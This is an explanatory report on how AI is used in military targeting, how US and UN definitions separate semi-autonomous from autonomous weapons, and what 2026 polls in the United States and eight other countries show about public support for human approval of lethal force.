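# Public attitudes to AI in military targeting, and government policies on human control of lethal force

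## How a military target is chosen and where a human can decide

Military targeting is the process of finding, choosing and attacking people and objects. Intelligence analysts, lawyers, commanders and weapon crews take part, and software does a growing share of their work. Some programs recognise vehicles in drone video, and others propose targets for an officer to approve. Some weapons can find and attack a target without anyone approving the strike.

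Public argument about AI in military targeting relies heavily on the claims that AI "selects targets" and that humans stay "in control". Neither phrase has one fixed meaning, because selecting a target takes several steps, and a person can decide at all, some or none of them.

### From detection to assessment

NATO has published its targeting procedure in detail. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a working paper by an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, follows that procedure step by step and examines which parts a machine can do.

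1. Detection. A drone camera, a satellite or an intercepted signal gives the first sign of the truck. Software suits this step because there is far more video and signal data than people can watch. Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, applies computer vision to drone video and satellite images to detect objects, classify them and track them.
2. Identification. Analysts work out what the truck is, where it is and what it does for the enemy. Software can compare its physical or technical signature with a stored profile of a rocket launcher.
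3. Nomination. Staff put the truck forward for attack and rank it against other candidates. AI tools reportedly help with the ranking. Habsora, an Israeli system also known as the Gospel, reportedly combines several kinds of intelligence to suggest targets to analysts.
4. Legal and civilian-harm review. Reviewers ask whether the truck is a lawful target, whether the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire) permit the attack, and what harm civilians would suffer. NATO splits this work, checking lawfulness before nomination and weighing civilian harm after it. Software can help to corroborate a claim: Habsora reportedly checks that a flagged phone number is at the address in question. Judging whether a piece of intelligence is credible is much harder to automate.
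5. Approval. A commander with the necessary authority puts the truck on the list of targets that units may attack. Software can prepare the case for this decision.
6. Attack. The crew must first make a "positive identification", meaning that they confirm that the object in front of them really is the truck on the list. Software can track the truck, time the shot and steer the missile.
7. Assessment. Staff establish what the attack did. Some automatic guns do this for themselves and check whether they have destroyed the incoming missile.

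NATO calls the slower process for choosing targets deliberate targeting. If a target such as a truck appears during an operation, staff use dynamic targeting, a compressed sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. They apply the same criteria less formally, often with less information about the target. Software saves the most time in dynamic targeting, where officers also have the least time to disagree with its output.

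Sari's main point about the procedure is that staff choose targets gradually, narrowing a large pool with one filter after another, rather than at a single moment. The first filter is a political decision by the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, about which kinds of target may be considered. Sari finds that AI tools are now used at every stage, but that no existing system runs the whole process. In some cases an officer still has an open decision to make, while in others the officer only confirms what the software proposes. Both formally count as human approval, and much of the dispute over "meaningful human control" is about whether they should.

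### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, puts three duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to tell civilians from fighters, and civilian objects from military ones, and to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and to take feasible steps to spare civilians.

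For weapons that find their own targets, it is hard to decide when the target must be verified. An officer who sends a missile at a particular truck can check that truck before launch, but one who switches on a weapon to search for rocket trucks cannot, because nobody knows which truck it will find. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the operator must finish verifying before launch. Sari disagrees, arguing that the duty to verify concerns the actual object under attack and so continues until somebody or something has identified that object. Proportionality raises the same problem, since nobody can weigh the harm to bystanders around a truck that has not been found.

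Sari's reading of the duty seems the more natural one, but it has the uncomfortable consequence that part of the checking falls to the machine. To reduce this problem, the ICRC wants states to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon sent after the bus because of its earlier use could hit it when it was civilian again. A tank or warship poses much less of this risk.

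### The types of weapon and the "loop"

Three terms cover most of the technology. Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or particular groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. AI decision support is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to people. Maven and Habsora are decision support systems. They apply no force, and a person makes at least one decision before their output leads to an attack.

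A second set of terms describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, nothing is attacked until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can step in. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 analysis, equates "in the loop" roughly with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with weapons the Pentagon calls operator-supervised.

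AI and autonomy are also separate. According to an explainer from the Turkish outlet Anews, the operator of a remotely piloted drone may make every decision, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

The exact American definitions are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the policy that governs such weapons in the US armed forces. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The operator-supervised kind belongs to this category too. Its design must "provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has picked. (The Directive's main requirement, that weapons allow "appropriate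 levels of human judgment", is a different matter from these categories and does not amount to a person approving each attack.)

The Pentagon's distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends largely on the term "specific target groups". Its examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A weapon that attacks one formation chosen by an officer is semi-autonomous. A weapon that attacks any tank of a given model is autonomous, even if an officer chose the model, because all tanks of one model do not count as a specific target group.

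### The description in the UN talks

Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 their expert group adopted a working description, which Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) sets out. A lethal autonomous weapon system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

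This resembles the American definition and is nearly identical to it on target groups. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the Chair put several shared understandings on record before the group adopted the text. One is that a formation that military personnel have chosen differs from a class of targets from which the system chooses. A weapon that chooses targets from within a class still fits the description.

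The Pentagon's category also covers non-lethal force, while the UN group's covers only systems that can kill. The UN wording lists three functions and the American wording two. An earlier UN draft had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a disarmament group's account of the 2025 talks, lists the addition of "identify" among the session's most disputed issues. If a weapon has to perform every function on the list to qualify, each added function makes it easier for a government to argue that its own weapon falls outside the definition.

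Whether a definition depends on intention or capability matters more in practice. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what people intend it to attack, whereas the definition of an autonomous one depends on what it can do. That leaves some doubt about how to classify a drone that could carry out a whole attack alone but whose crew must approve every strike. The UN Chair said more plainly that the test is what a system can do, whatever purpose its designers had in mind. On that reading, ordering the crew to approve each strike would not by itself take the drone out of the autonomous category.

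Another question is where a weapon system ends. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components. Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Under that wording, the station was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. The final wording, "operating together", is looser. The Chair said that it has the same meaning, but Sari doubts this because, in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the parts that find, check and strike a target may change from one attack to the next. Assets that nobody would call weapons might then count as parts of one.

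Decision-support systems fall outside both categories. The Directive applies only to weapon systems, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, judged that the group's draft wording would not cover AI tools like those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza.

### One truck, four arrangements

Take the truck on the country road again, and let the way of attacking it change.

In the first arrangement, an analyst watching drone video notices the truck, concludes that it carries rockets and proposes an attack. An officer approves, and an aircraft launches a guided missile at it. Because people found and chose the target, a human is in the loop and the missile is semi-autonomous.

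In the second case, software scans the video from many drones at once, flags the truck, matches it to a profile and puts it at the top of a list. An officer looks at the recommendation and approves it, and the same aircraft launches the same missile. The human is still in the loop and the missile is semi-autonomous, because the Directive allows software to cue possible targets as long as the operator decides which ones to select. The Pentagon would therefore say the officer selected the truck, although in ordinary English the software selected it and the officer agreed.

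In the third, an officer sends out an armed drone with instructions to attack rocket trucks inside a certain area for an hour. The drone detects the truck, matches it to the profile and begins its attack. The officer watches on a screen and can call off the attack. This is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, with a human on the loop.

In the fourth arrangement, the human is out of the loop. The drone and its instructions are the same, but there is no radio link and nobody is watching. The officer may never learn exactly which vehicle the drone hit, or when.

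The phrase "AI selects the target" fairly describes the second, third and fourth arrangements. If someone tells a pollster that AI should not select targets, the answer alone does not show whether they object to a ranked list on an officer's desk or to a drone that nobody can recall. Official language is just as ambiguous, since a spokesperson could claim human involvement even in the fourth arrangement because a person chose the type of target, the area and the hour. Sari argues more carefully that even a truly autonomous weapon does not automate selection completely, because people set the category of target.

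The arrangements differ most clearly when a target has been misidentified, for example if the truck is carrying irrigation pipes. In the first arrangement, an analyst, a reviewer or the aircrew might notice the mistake. In the second, the officer might notice it if there is time to check more than the recommendation. In the third, the officer has to notice it after the attack has started and before it ends. In the fourth, only the drone's own software could prevent the strike.

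### Hard cases

Warships have carried automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades. The best known, the American Phalanx, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. It searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. It is therefore an autonomous weapon under the American definition, although few people think of such guns when they hear the term. The Directive exempts supervised systems of this kind from the special senior review that other autonomous weapons need, because they target objects rather than people and defend crewed ships and manned bases against sudden or massed attacks. Whether they fit the UN description is less obvious, since shooting down a missile kills nobody. But the guns can also fire at military aircraft with crews aboard, and on the Chair's reading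 that capability is enough to include them.

Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when the crew is no longer involved. The Directive still classes them as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the targets they chose. The classification therefore depends on how the crew uses the missile. A missile fired at a lone ship in open water is semi-autonomous, but the same missile fired into a crowded strait to hit whatever it found would not meet the condition.

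Even a properly chosen group of targets can break up before the weapons arrive. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The Directive leaves open whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one, although nobody can be sure that each belonged to the original formation.

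Loitering munitions are explosive drones that can circle over an area before diving on a target, and they differ in how much control a human has over the strike. Operators flew early versions of the American Switchblade 600 until the final dive. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and destroys radar transmitters, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can fly a whole mission by themselves, as having an operator "on the loop". But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which is a human in the loop. A UN report of 2021 described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but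 the manufacturer rejects that account. An outsider who examined the wreckage could learn what such a drone was able to do, but probably not whether someone had approved the strike.

The land mine is the oldest of these puzzles. A soldier lays it, and it later explodes under whoever or whatever sets it off, with no further human decision. *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (Al Qubaisi, 2025) counts anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines among existing autonomous weapons, but the Directive excludes mines by name. One defense of the exclusion is that a mine does not select a target, since selecting means choosing among alternatives and a pressure fuse makes no comparison. That distinction makes little difference to the victim, and the ICRC's proposed ban reflects this. It would cover autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or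 more persons", which describes an anti-personnel mine as well as a drone with a camera.

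## What Americans say about AI target selection and autonomous weapons

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 American adults by telephone, "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?" Fifty-one percent opposed it, 36% supported it and 13% gave no opinion (Quinnipiac University, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The question is ambiguous, because "select" could mean anything from recommending a target to attacking it unaided.

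Interviewers called people between 19 and 23 March, a few weeks after the United States went to war with Iran. The Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, because the company had refused to let the armed forces use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Military AI was in the news, but most people had not followed it closely. As late as September, according to Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026), only 8% of Americans had heard "a lot" about the use of AI in the Iran war.

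### How much weight 51% can bear

Quinnipiac gives a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. A simple random sample of 1,397 people would have a margin of about 2.6, but pollsters give some people's answers more weight to make the sample resemble the country, which reduces precision. This poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 880 people. If Quinnipiac had reached every adult in the country, the share opposed would probably have fallen between 48% and 54%.

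More likely than not, a majority of Americans opposes AI target selection, but the poll is not conclusive. Quinnipiac's phrase, "a slight majority", is fair. The evidence that more Americans oppose it than support it is much stronger. The gap is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. That is nearly twice the ordinary margin, because each person who switches sides changes the gap by two people.

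The results also depend on how one counts people without an opinion. Excluding them raises opposition from 51% to 59%, while grouping them all with supporters gives a split of 51 to 49, practically a tie. A campaigner could cite the 59% figure, and a Pentagon spokesperson could truthfully reply that 49% of Americans did not oppose the practice.

These figures don't show how respondents understood the question. Quinnipiac offered only support or opposition, so nobody could choose an arrangement in which software proposes a target and an officer decides. Another question in the same poll did offer a combination. Asked to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted to rely on both, 14% on a human alone and 3% on the AI alone. Some of the 51% who opposed AI target selection might have accepted a similar combination, and some of the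 36% who supported it probably assumed one.

Quinnipiac also asked about "the military using AI in surveillance for security purposes", which 45% supported and 44% opposed. Opposition to target selection therefore doesn't just reflect opposition to military AI in general. The comparison is rough, though, because respondents could have taken "surveillance" to mean watching an enemy's rocket launchers or watching Americans.

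### Party and age

In this poll, Republicans supported AI target selection by 56% to 27%, while Democrats opposed it by 72% to 20%. Independents were closer to the Democrats, with 56% opposed and 36% in support. Saying only that Americans oppose AI targeting therefore leaves out the majority support among Republicans.

Age matters almost as much. Among Gen Z, whom Quinnipiac defines as people born from 1997 to 2008, 69% opposed AI target selection and 24% supported it. Opposition falls with each older generation, to 60% among Millennials, 47% among Gen X, 40% among Baby Boomers and 32% among the Silent Generation, born before 1946. The largest change in support between neighbouring generations is from 27% among Millennials to 42% among Gen X, which puts the dividing line at about age 45. Figures for each generation are less precise than the national ones because they come from smaller samples,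 so differences of a few points between neighbouring groups mean little. The 37-point difference in opposition between the youngest and the oldest is too large to be sampling error.

Women opposed it by 55% to 29%, while men were fairly evenly divided, at 48% to 42%. Opposition varied little by education, at 54% among people with a four-year degree and 50% among those without one. Households earning more than $200,000 were the only income group in which supporters matched opponents.

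Young Americans are much more opposed than their elders to armed forces choosing targets with AI, but they trust AI somewhat more, so distrust of AI does not seem to explain their opposition. In the same poll, 26% of Gen Z thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, compared with 15% of Baby Boomers and 6% of the Silent Generation. In a later survey, from July, YouGov (2026) found that 22% of adults under 30 trusted AI to make ethical decisions, compared with 11% of all adults, though 69% of those under 30 did not.

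They may object partly to the people who would be using the software. Gen Z also opposed military AI surveillance, by 58% to 36%. The party gap is also consistent with this, since a Republican president was running an unpopular war. In early March The Economist/YouGov (2026) found that 52% of adult citizens disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of Iran and 39% approved. The war cannot be the whole explanation, because Gallup had already found in 2025 that adults under 40, women and Democrats were more likely than others to expect AI to make national security risks worse. Some of the age gap may also reflect party, because young people are more likely to be Democrats. Quinnipiac's published tables do not break down party by age, so they cannot show how much.

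### Weapons that fire without human approval

Pollsters have asked more often about weapons that act without a person's approval, usually on behalf of organisations involved in the debate. On 25 February 2026 the polling company Morning Consult questioned 1,976 adults online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington. Morning Consult's memo to ITIF, *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), paraphrases most of the questions.

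Forty-nine percent wanted the United States to research "AI-controlled weapons" but not deploy them, 21% wanted to develop and deploy them, and 13% opposed even research. The memo does not give answers for the remaining 17%, who presumably had no opinion. In total, 62% were against deployment, a larger majority than Quinnipiac found against target selection. Republicans were more willing than Democrats to deploy the weapons, by 35% to 16%, but research without deployment was still the most popular answer among Republicans, at 44%.

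Seventy-nine percent of adults, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans, thought that a human being should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Thirty-five percent of Republicans wanted AI-controlled weapons in the field, so at least 16% of Republicans must have given both answers. They may have pictured a semi-autonomous weapon, which flies and aims itself but waits for permission to fire, or they may not have noticed any conflict. Either way, some respondents did not take "AI-controlled weapons" to mean weapons that fire without a human decision.

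The agreement between the parties also helps explain Quinnipiac's party gap. A Republican can support using AI to select targets and still insist that an officer approve each strike, as in the case where software puts the truck at the top of a list. Democrats who opposed AI target selection may have objected even to that arrangement, or they may have pictured a drone with nobody in charge.

Morning Consult came closest to the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon when it asked how concerned people were about "AI-controlled weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement". Fifty-four percent were very concerned. That figure is hard to interpret because people seem to have given much the same answer about all six threats in the poll, from online misinformation to other countries' use of military AI, with between 53% and 56% very concerned about each. The memo reports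 that majorities were very concerned about every threat and that the pattern "holds across party lines", but 49% of Republicans were very concerned about autonomous weapons.

The following month, between 6 and 8 March, Morning Consult polled 2,200 adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger safeguards on AI. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) gives the full question wording and the number of people behind each answer. It found that 72% supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can take a life, 13% opposed it and 15% were not sure. When Morning Consult reworded the question slightly to ask whether "U.S. military policy" should require this, 73% said yes.

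The Economist/YouGov poll of 6–9 March contained no question about targeting or autonomous weapons, though it is sometimes grouped with these surveys. Its two questions on military AI were whether companies should be able to restrict how the armed forces use their tools, and whether the military's use of AI tools would make the country safer. On the second, 22% thought it would, 25% thought it would make the country less safe, 15% expected no difference and 38% were not sure. The July question about trusting AI to make ethical decisions did not mention AI weapons either, though the answers may help to explain attitudes to them.

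### The questions side by side

The table shows these questions alongside one from Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), a poll in which people spoke their answers. All the surveys are from 2026.

| Who asked, when and how | What they asked | Result | Arrangement of human and machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March; 1,397 adults, live telephone interviews | Support or oppose "using AI to select military targets" | 36% support, 51% oppose, 13% no opinion | Unclear: anything from a list that an officer approves to a drone acting alone |
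| Morning Consult for ITIF, 25 February; 1,976 adults online | Whether a human should always make the final decision on lethal force (paraphrase) | 79% say yes | Human in the loop |
| Morning Consult for ITIF, same poll | What to do about "AI-controlled weapons" (paraphrase) | 49% research only, 21% deploy, 13% no research | Probably an autonomous weapon, but the phrase allows for human approval |
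| Americans for Responsible Innovation, with Morning Consult, 6–8 March; 2,200 adults | Lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment, not be left entirely to" AI | 75% agree, 11% disagree, 14% not sure | Excludes only the case where people play no part |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, same poll | Whether AI weapons should "ever" be free to kill in war "on their own", with no person taking the last decision | 29% agree, 57% disagree, 14% not sure | Autonomous weapon, with a human on the loop or out of it |
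| Americans for Responsible Innovation, same poll | Whether a human operator "must approve the use of lethal force" by an AI-powered system | 72% support, 13% oppose, 15% not sure | Human in the loop |
| The Economist/YouGov, 6–9 March; 1,563 adult citizens, online panel | Whether military use of "AI tools" makes the country safer | 22% more safe, 25% less safe, 15% no difference, 38% not sure | None in particular |
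| YouGov for *The Economist*, 25–27 July; 1,559 adult citizens, online panel | Whether people trust AI to make ethical decisions (paraphrase) | 11% do, 73% do not | None: not about weapons |
| Slingshot Strategies, 23 March–3 April; 1,087 adults, spoken answers | Feelings about AI helping to "identify over 2,000 targets in Iran" | More in support than in any other group; no percentage published | AI decision support, with no mention of who approves |

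Majorities are roughly three-quarters whenever the question is whether a human should approve or take part in a decision to kill. Quinnipiac's result is much closer, but its question was about using AI to select targets and did not specify the human's role. The 51% and 79% figures therefore measure different attitudes, and comparing them cannot show whether opposition grew or shrank in the month between the polls.

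### What a change of wording does

In the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, only 13% opposed the rule that a human must approve lethal force. Yet 29% agreed that AI weapons should sometimes be allowed to decide alone to take a life, which the rule would forbid.

The word "ever" probably accounts for some of the difference. Someone who wants human approval nearly always, but would let a ship's automatic gun shoot down an incoming missile, could answer yes to both questions. The answer scale may account for more. Morning Consult confusingly asked a yes-or-no question ("Do you believe...") but recorded answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Some people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. This was the poll's only question on lethal force where agreeing meant favoring machine control. Acquiescence would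 have raised the 29% on this question, as well as the 75% and 72% on the questions where agreeing meant favoring human control. Real support for human approval in that sample may lie somewhere between 57% and 75%, which is still a solid majority.

The statement that drew 75% agreement is a weak test for a different reason. It contrasts "meaningful human judgment" with leaving decisions "entirely" to AI, which hardly any government or arms company defends. A Pentagon official could agree with the statement without changing any policy. The two questions about an operator's approval are more demanding and more useful to policymakers.

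Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), the firm's own account of its survey, gives the most striking example of a wording effect. People answered open-ended questions into a microphone, and Slingshot transcribed and categorized the answers. When asked what they thought about AI in war, respondents leaned against it. Slingshot then asked about a specific case, telling them that the American military had used AI to process a mass of data and "identify over 2,000 targets in Iran", about half of them in the first 24 hours, and could not have worked so fast without it. Supporters were the largest group in the answers to this second question.

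Slingshot attributes the shift to the difference between an abstract question and a specific one, and adds that people were distinguishing AI that analyzes from AI that decides. Both ideas are plausible. The second matches the difference between software that flags the truck for an officer and a drone that attacks it. It also fits Quinnipiac's poll, which used the verb "select" at almost the same time and found more opponents than supporters. "Select" sounds more like deciding what to do about something than "identify" does, which sounds like finding it.

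But the two Slingshot questions differ in too many ways to show which difference affected the answers. The supposedly abstract one opened with the Anthropic dispute. Respondents heard that the company had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and that the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) had blacklisted it and signed a deal with a rival. They therefore had surveillance and punishment in mind when they gave an opinion on AI in war. The question about Iran relied on the military's own description and gave speed as a benefit. It didn't mention errors, civilian deaths or human approval, although a listener might have assumed that humans approved the strikes.

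In February, American missiles hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them young children, according to Mother Jones. Several of Slingshot's respondents brought up the school unprompted as evidence that AI targeting was already failing, although it was not established that AI had picked the school. A 34-year-old Republican from Michigan thought that using AI this way seemed like a good idea but worried about which other civilians might die because of its calculations. A 35-year-old Democrat from Florida argued that the point of using AI was to finish wars faster and risk fewer American lives.

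To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster could split the sample at random and read "select" to one half and "identify" to the other, changing only that word. A third group could be told that an officer checks each target. Guyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology and Acknowledgements*, describe split-sample wording experiments in a survey on American foreign policy for the Institute for Global Affairs. Slingshot reports no such split and doesn't publish percentages for the two questions, so "a plurality" could mean 35% or 49%. Its poll does show that a sample can lean against AI in war and then lean towards a particular use of it a moment later, so any single headline number calls for caution.

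### Sponsors, panels and people who are not sure

A sponsor can influence a poll without changing the data, by choosing what to ask and which answer to put in the headline. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) is a web version of the Morning Consult memo, with identical numbers. The memo's title emphasises human control and warrantless surveillance, while the think tank's headline is about the rights of technology companies.

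Rocco (2026), in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, announced the other Morning Consult poll on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation. The headline is about right for weapons but too strong for surveillance. Seventy-six percent were concerned about government surveillance with AI, but 57% supported limits on the government's surveillance tools when asked directly. The release also calls the respondents "American voters", although 22% were not voters. The group was hardly neutral, since its president, Brad Carson, had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

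Still, the sponsorship is not reason enough to dismiss the results. The two sponsors are different kinds of organisation, yet they got similar results, 79% and 72–73%, when they asked whether a human must make or approve the final decision to kill. Their motives give more reason to doubt what the polls emphasise than to doubt the figures. A worse problem is that no sponsor in this group had an interest in asking the opposite question, such as whether a ship's crew should have to approve each shot at a missile that is seconds away.

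How pollsters reach people also matters. Quinnipiac dialled landlines and mobile phones at random, so nearly every adult with a telephone had some chance of a call. YouGov draws on an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys. It selects panel members to match a random sample from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, then weights the results by age, sex, race, education, region, past vote and other characteristics. Morning Consult also weighted its online sample to resemble the adult population. Such adjustments work better for characteristics that pollsters measure than for those they don't. Pollsters calculate margins of error for online polls on the assumption that the volunteers are otherwise like everybody else.

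There is no sign that the online Economist/YouGov poll included too many people who are comfortable with AI, a possible concern with online panels on this subject. In that poll, 31% of respondents had never used AI themselves. In Quinnipiac's telephone poll the same month, 27% of adults volunteered that they had never used AI tools, though the questions were not identical.

Telephone and online polls also differ in how they treat people without a view. Quinnipiac's telephone interviewers asked whether people supported or opposed AI target selection, so undecided people had to say so unprompted. Online polls usually list "not sure" as an option, and people choose it more readily. Guyer and colleagues flag that their 2026 survey added "not sure" as an option, because this can make opinion appear to have moved since earlier surveys when only the answer options have changed. The share who are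 unsure also depends on the subject of the question. In the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, between 14% and 16% were not sure on the questions about lethal force and autonomous weapons, close to Quinnipiac's 13%. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 38% were not sure whether military AI makes the country safer. People seem much more likely to have a settled view on whether a human should approve a killing than on what military AI does for national security.

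The wording of a question can encourage either opposition or support. Phrases such as "take a human life" and "on their own" invite opposition. Morning Consult's memo for ITIF also reports that 71% wanted research and development on AI-controlled weapons to continue, but the statement they agreed with mentioned defending against enemies and added that the United States might choose not to deploy the weapons. Both additions make it easier to agree. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), Gallup found in 2025 that Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons by 48% to 39%, but a majority supported it when the question supposed that another country was building them.

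### Polls since July 2026

No poll published between July and early December 2026 appears to have repeated Quinnipiac's question or the questions about human approval of lethal force, although pollsters often asked about AI. In mid-September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans favoured slowing AI development but not stopping it. Its published summary includes no military question. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, led with the threat to human survival and safety standards for companies. In a result relevant to the argument about whom people distrust, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

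In October, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control*. That is close to the 79% who wanted a human to make the final decision on lethal force. However, the October question was about AI in general and reflected the fear that powerful models might escape human control, so it does not directly measure attitudes to weapons.

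The figures from February and March are therefore the latest on targeting and autonomous weapons. Since then, in June, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, with helping American forces strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. In September, Mother Jones reported, UN experts called the attack on the school in Minab a crime against humanity. If Slingshot's interviews are a guide, news like Stanley's would raise support for AI targeting and news like the UN experts' would lower it.

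## What people in other countries say

Most research on public opinion about autonomous weapons covers one country at a time, usually the United States, Britain or another Western state (Bode et al., 2024, *Cross cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*). *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports on an online survey that Ipsos conducted in early 2026 of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

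The researchers preregistered the study, recording their predictions and methods before they saw any answers. The paper reports that several of the predictions were wrong. Ipsos conducted the interviews from 28 January to 2 March, finishing before most of the news coverage of AI targeting in Iran and more than two weeks before Quinnipiac began calling Americans.

### Six uses of military AI

Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three involve no lethal force: analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three do involve lethal force: AI is "used to identify potential targets for future air strikes", suggests "attack options based on real-time data" during a battle, or runs a defence system that "automatically detects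 and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

The researchers arranged the uses in a grid by lethality and degree of automation, which rises from decision support through "human in the loop" to full autonomy. The labels fit loosely, and only full autonomy clearly removes the person from the decision. Identifying air-strike targets counts as decision support and suggesting attacks counts as human in the loop, but in both cases software makes a proposal and, presumably, an officer decides. The main difference is that the second officer is in the middle of a battle.

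The table gives average ratings, starting with the country that was least accepting of the autonomous system.

| Country | Satellite images | Evacuation routes | Jamming drones | Identifying air-strike targets | Suggesting attacks in combat | Destroying enemy units autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
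| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |

The autonomous system came last in all nine countries. People were readier to accept AI that identifies targets for air strikes, by margins that run from 0.3 of a point in Taiwan to 0.8 in the United Kingdom. Only the British average for the autonomous system is below the midpoint of the scale, which is 4. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, a slip that makes little difference to its conclusions.)

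Lethality by itself seems to matter less than autonomy. The three non-lethal uses average higher than the three lethal ones in every country, but much of the gap comes from lower ratings for the autonomous system. Without that system, the gap shrinks to about 0.3 of a point in the United States and almost nothing in Taiwan. Spaniards rated identifying air-strike targets (5.22) about as highly as recommending evacuation routes (5.20).

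The American ratings seem to conflict with Quinnipiac's poll, in which opponents of AI target selection outnumbered supporters. An average of 4.85 for target identification very probably means that more Americans approved than disapproved. The milder verb, "identify" instead of "select", may explain some of the difference, and so may the war that began between the two surveys. People may also consider something appropriate for an army to do without supporting it. The two results are also hard to compare because about a fifth of the Americans in the Ipsos sample gave no rating for target identification.

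The averages also hide disagreement. American ratings of the autonomous system have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1.97. It would be 2 if equal numbers of people had picked each point on the seven-point scale. The average of 4.31 therefore reflects a mix of many people who find the system entirely unacceptable and many who have no objection at all, rather than general mild approval.

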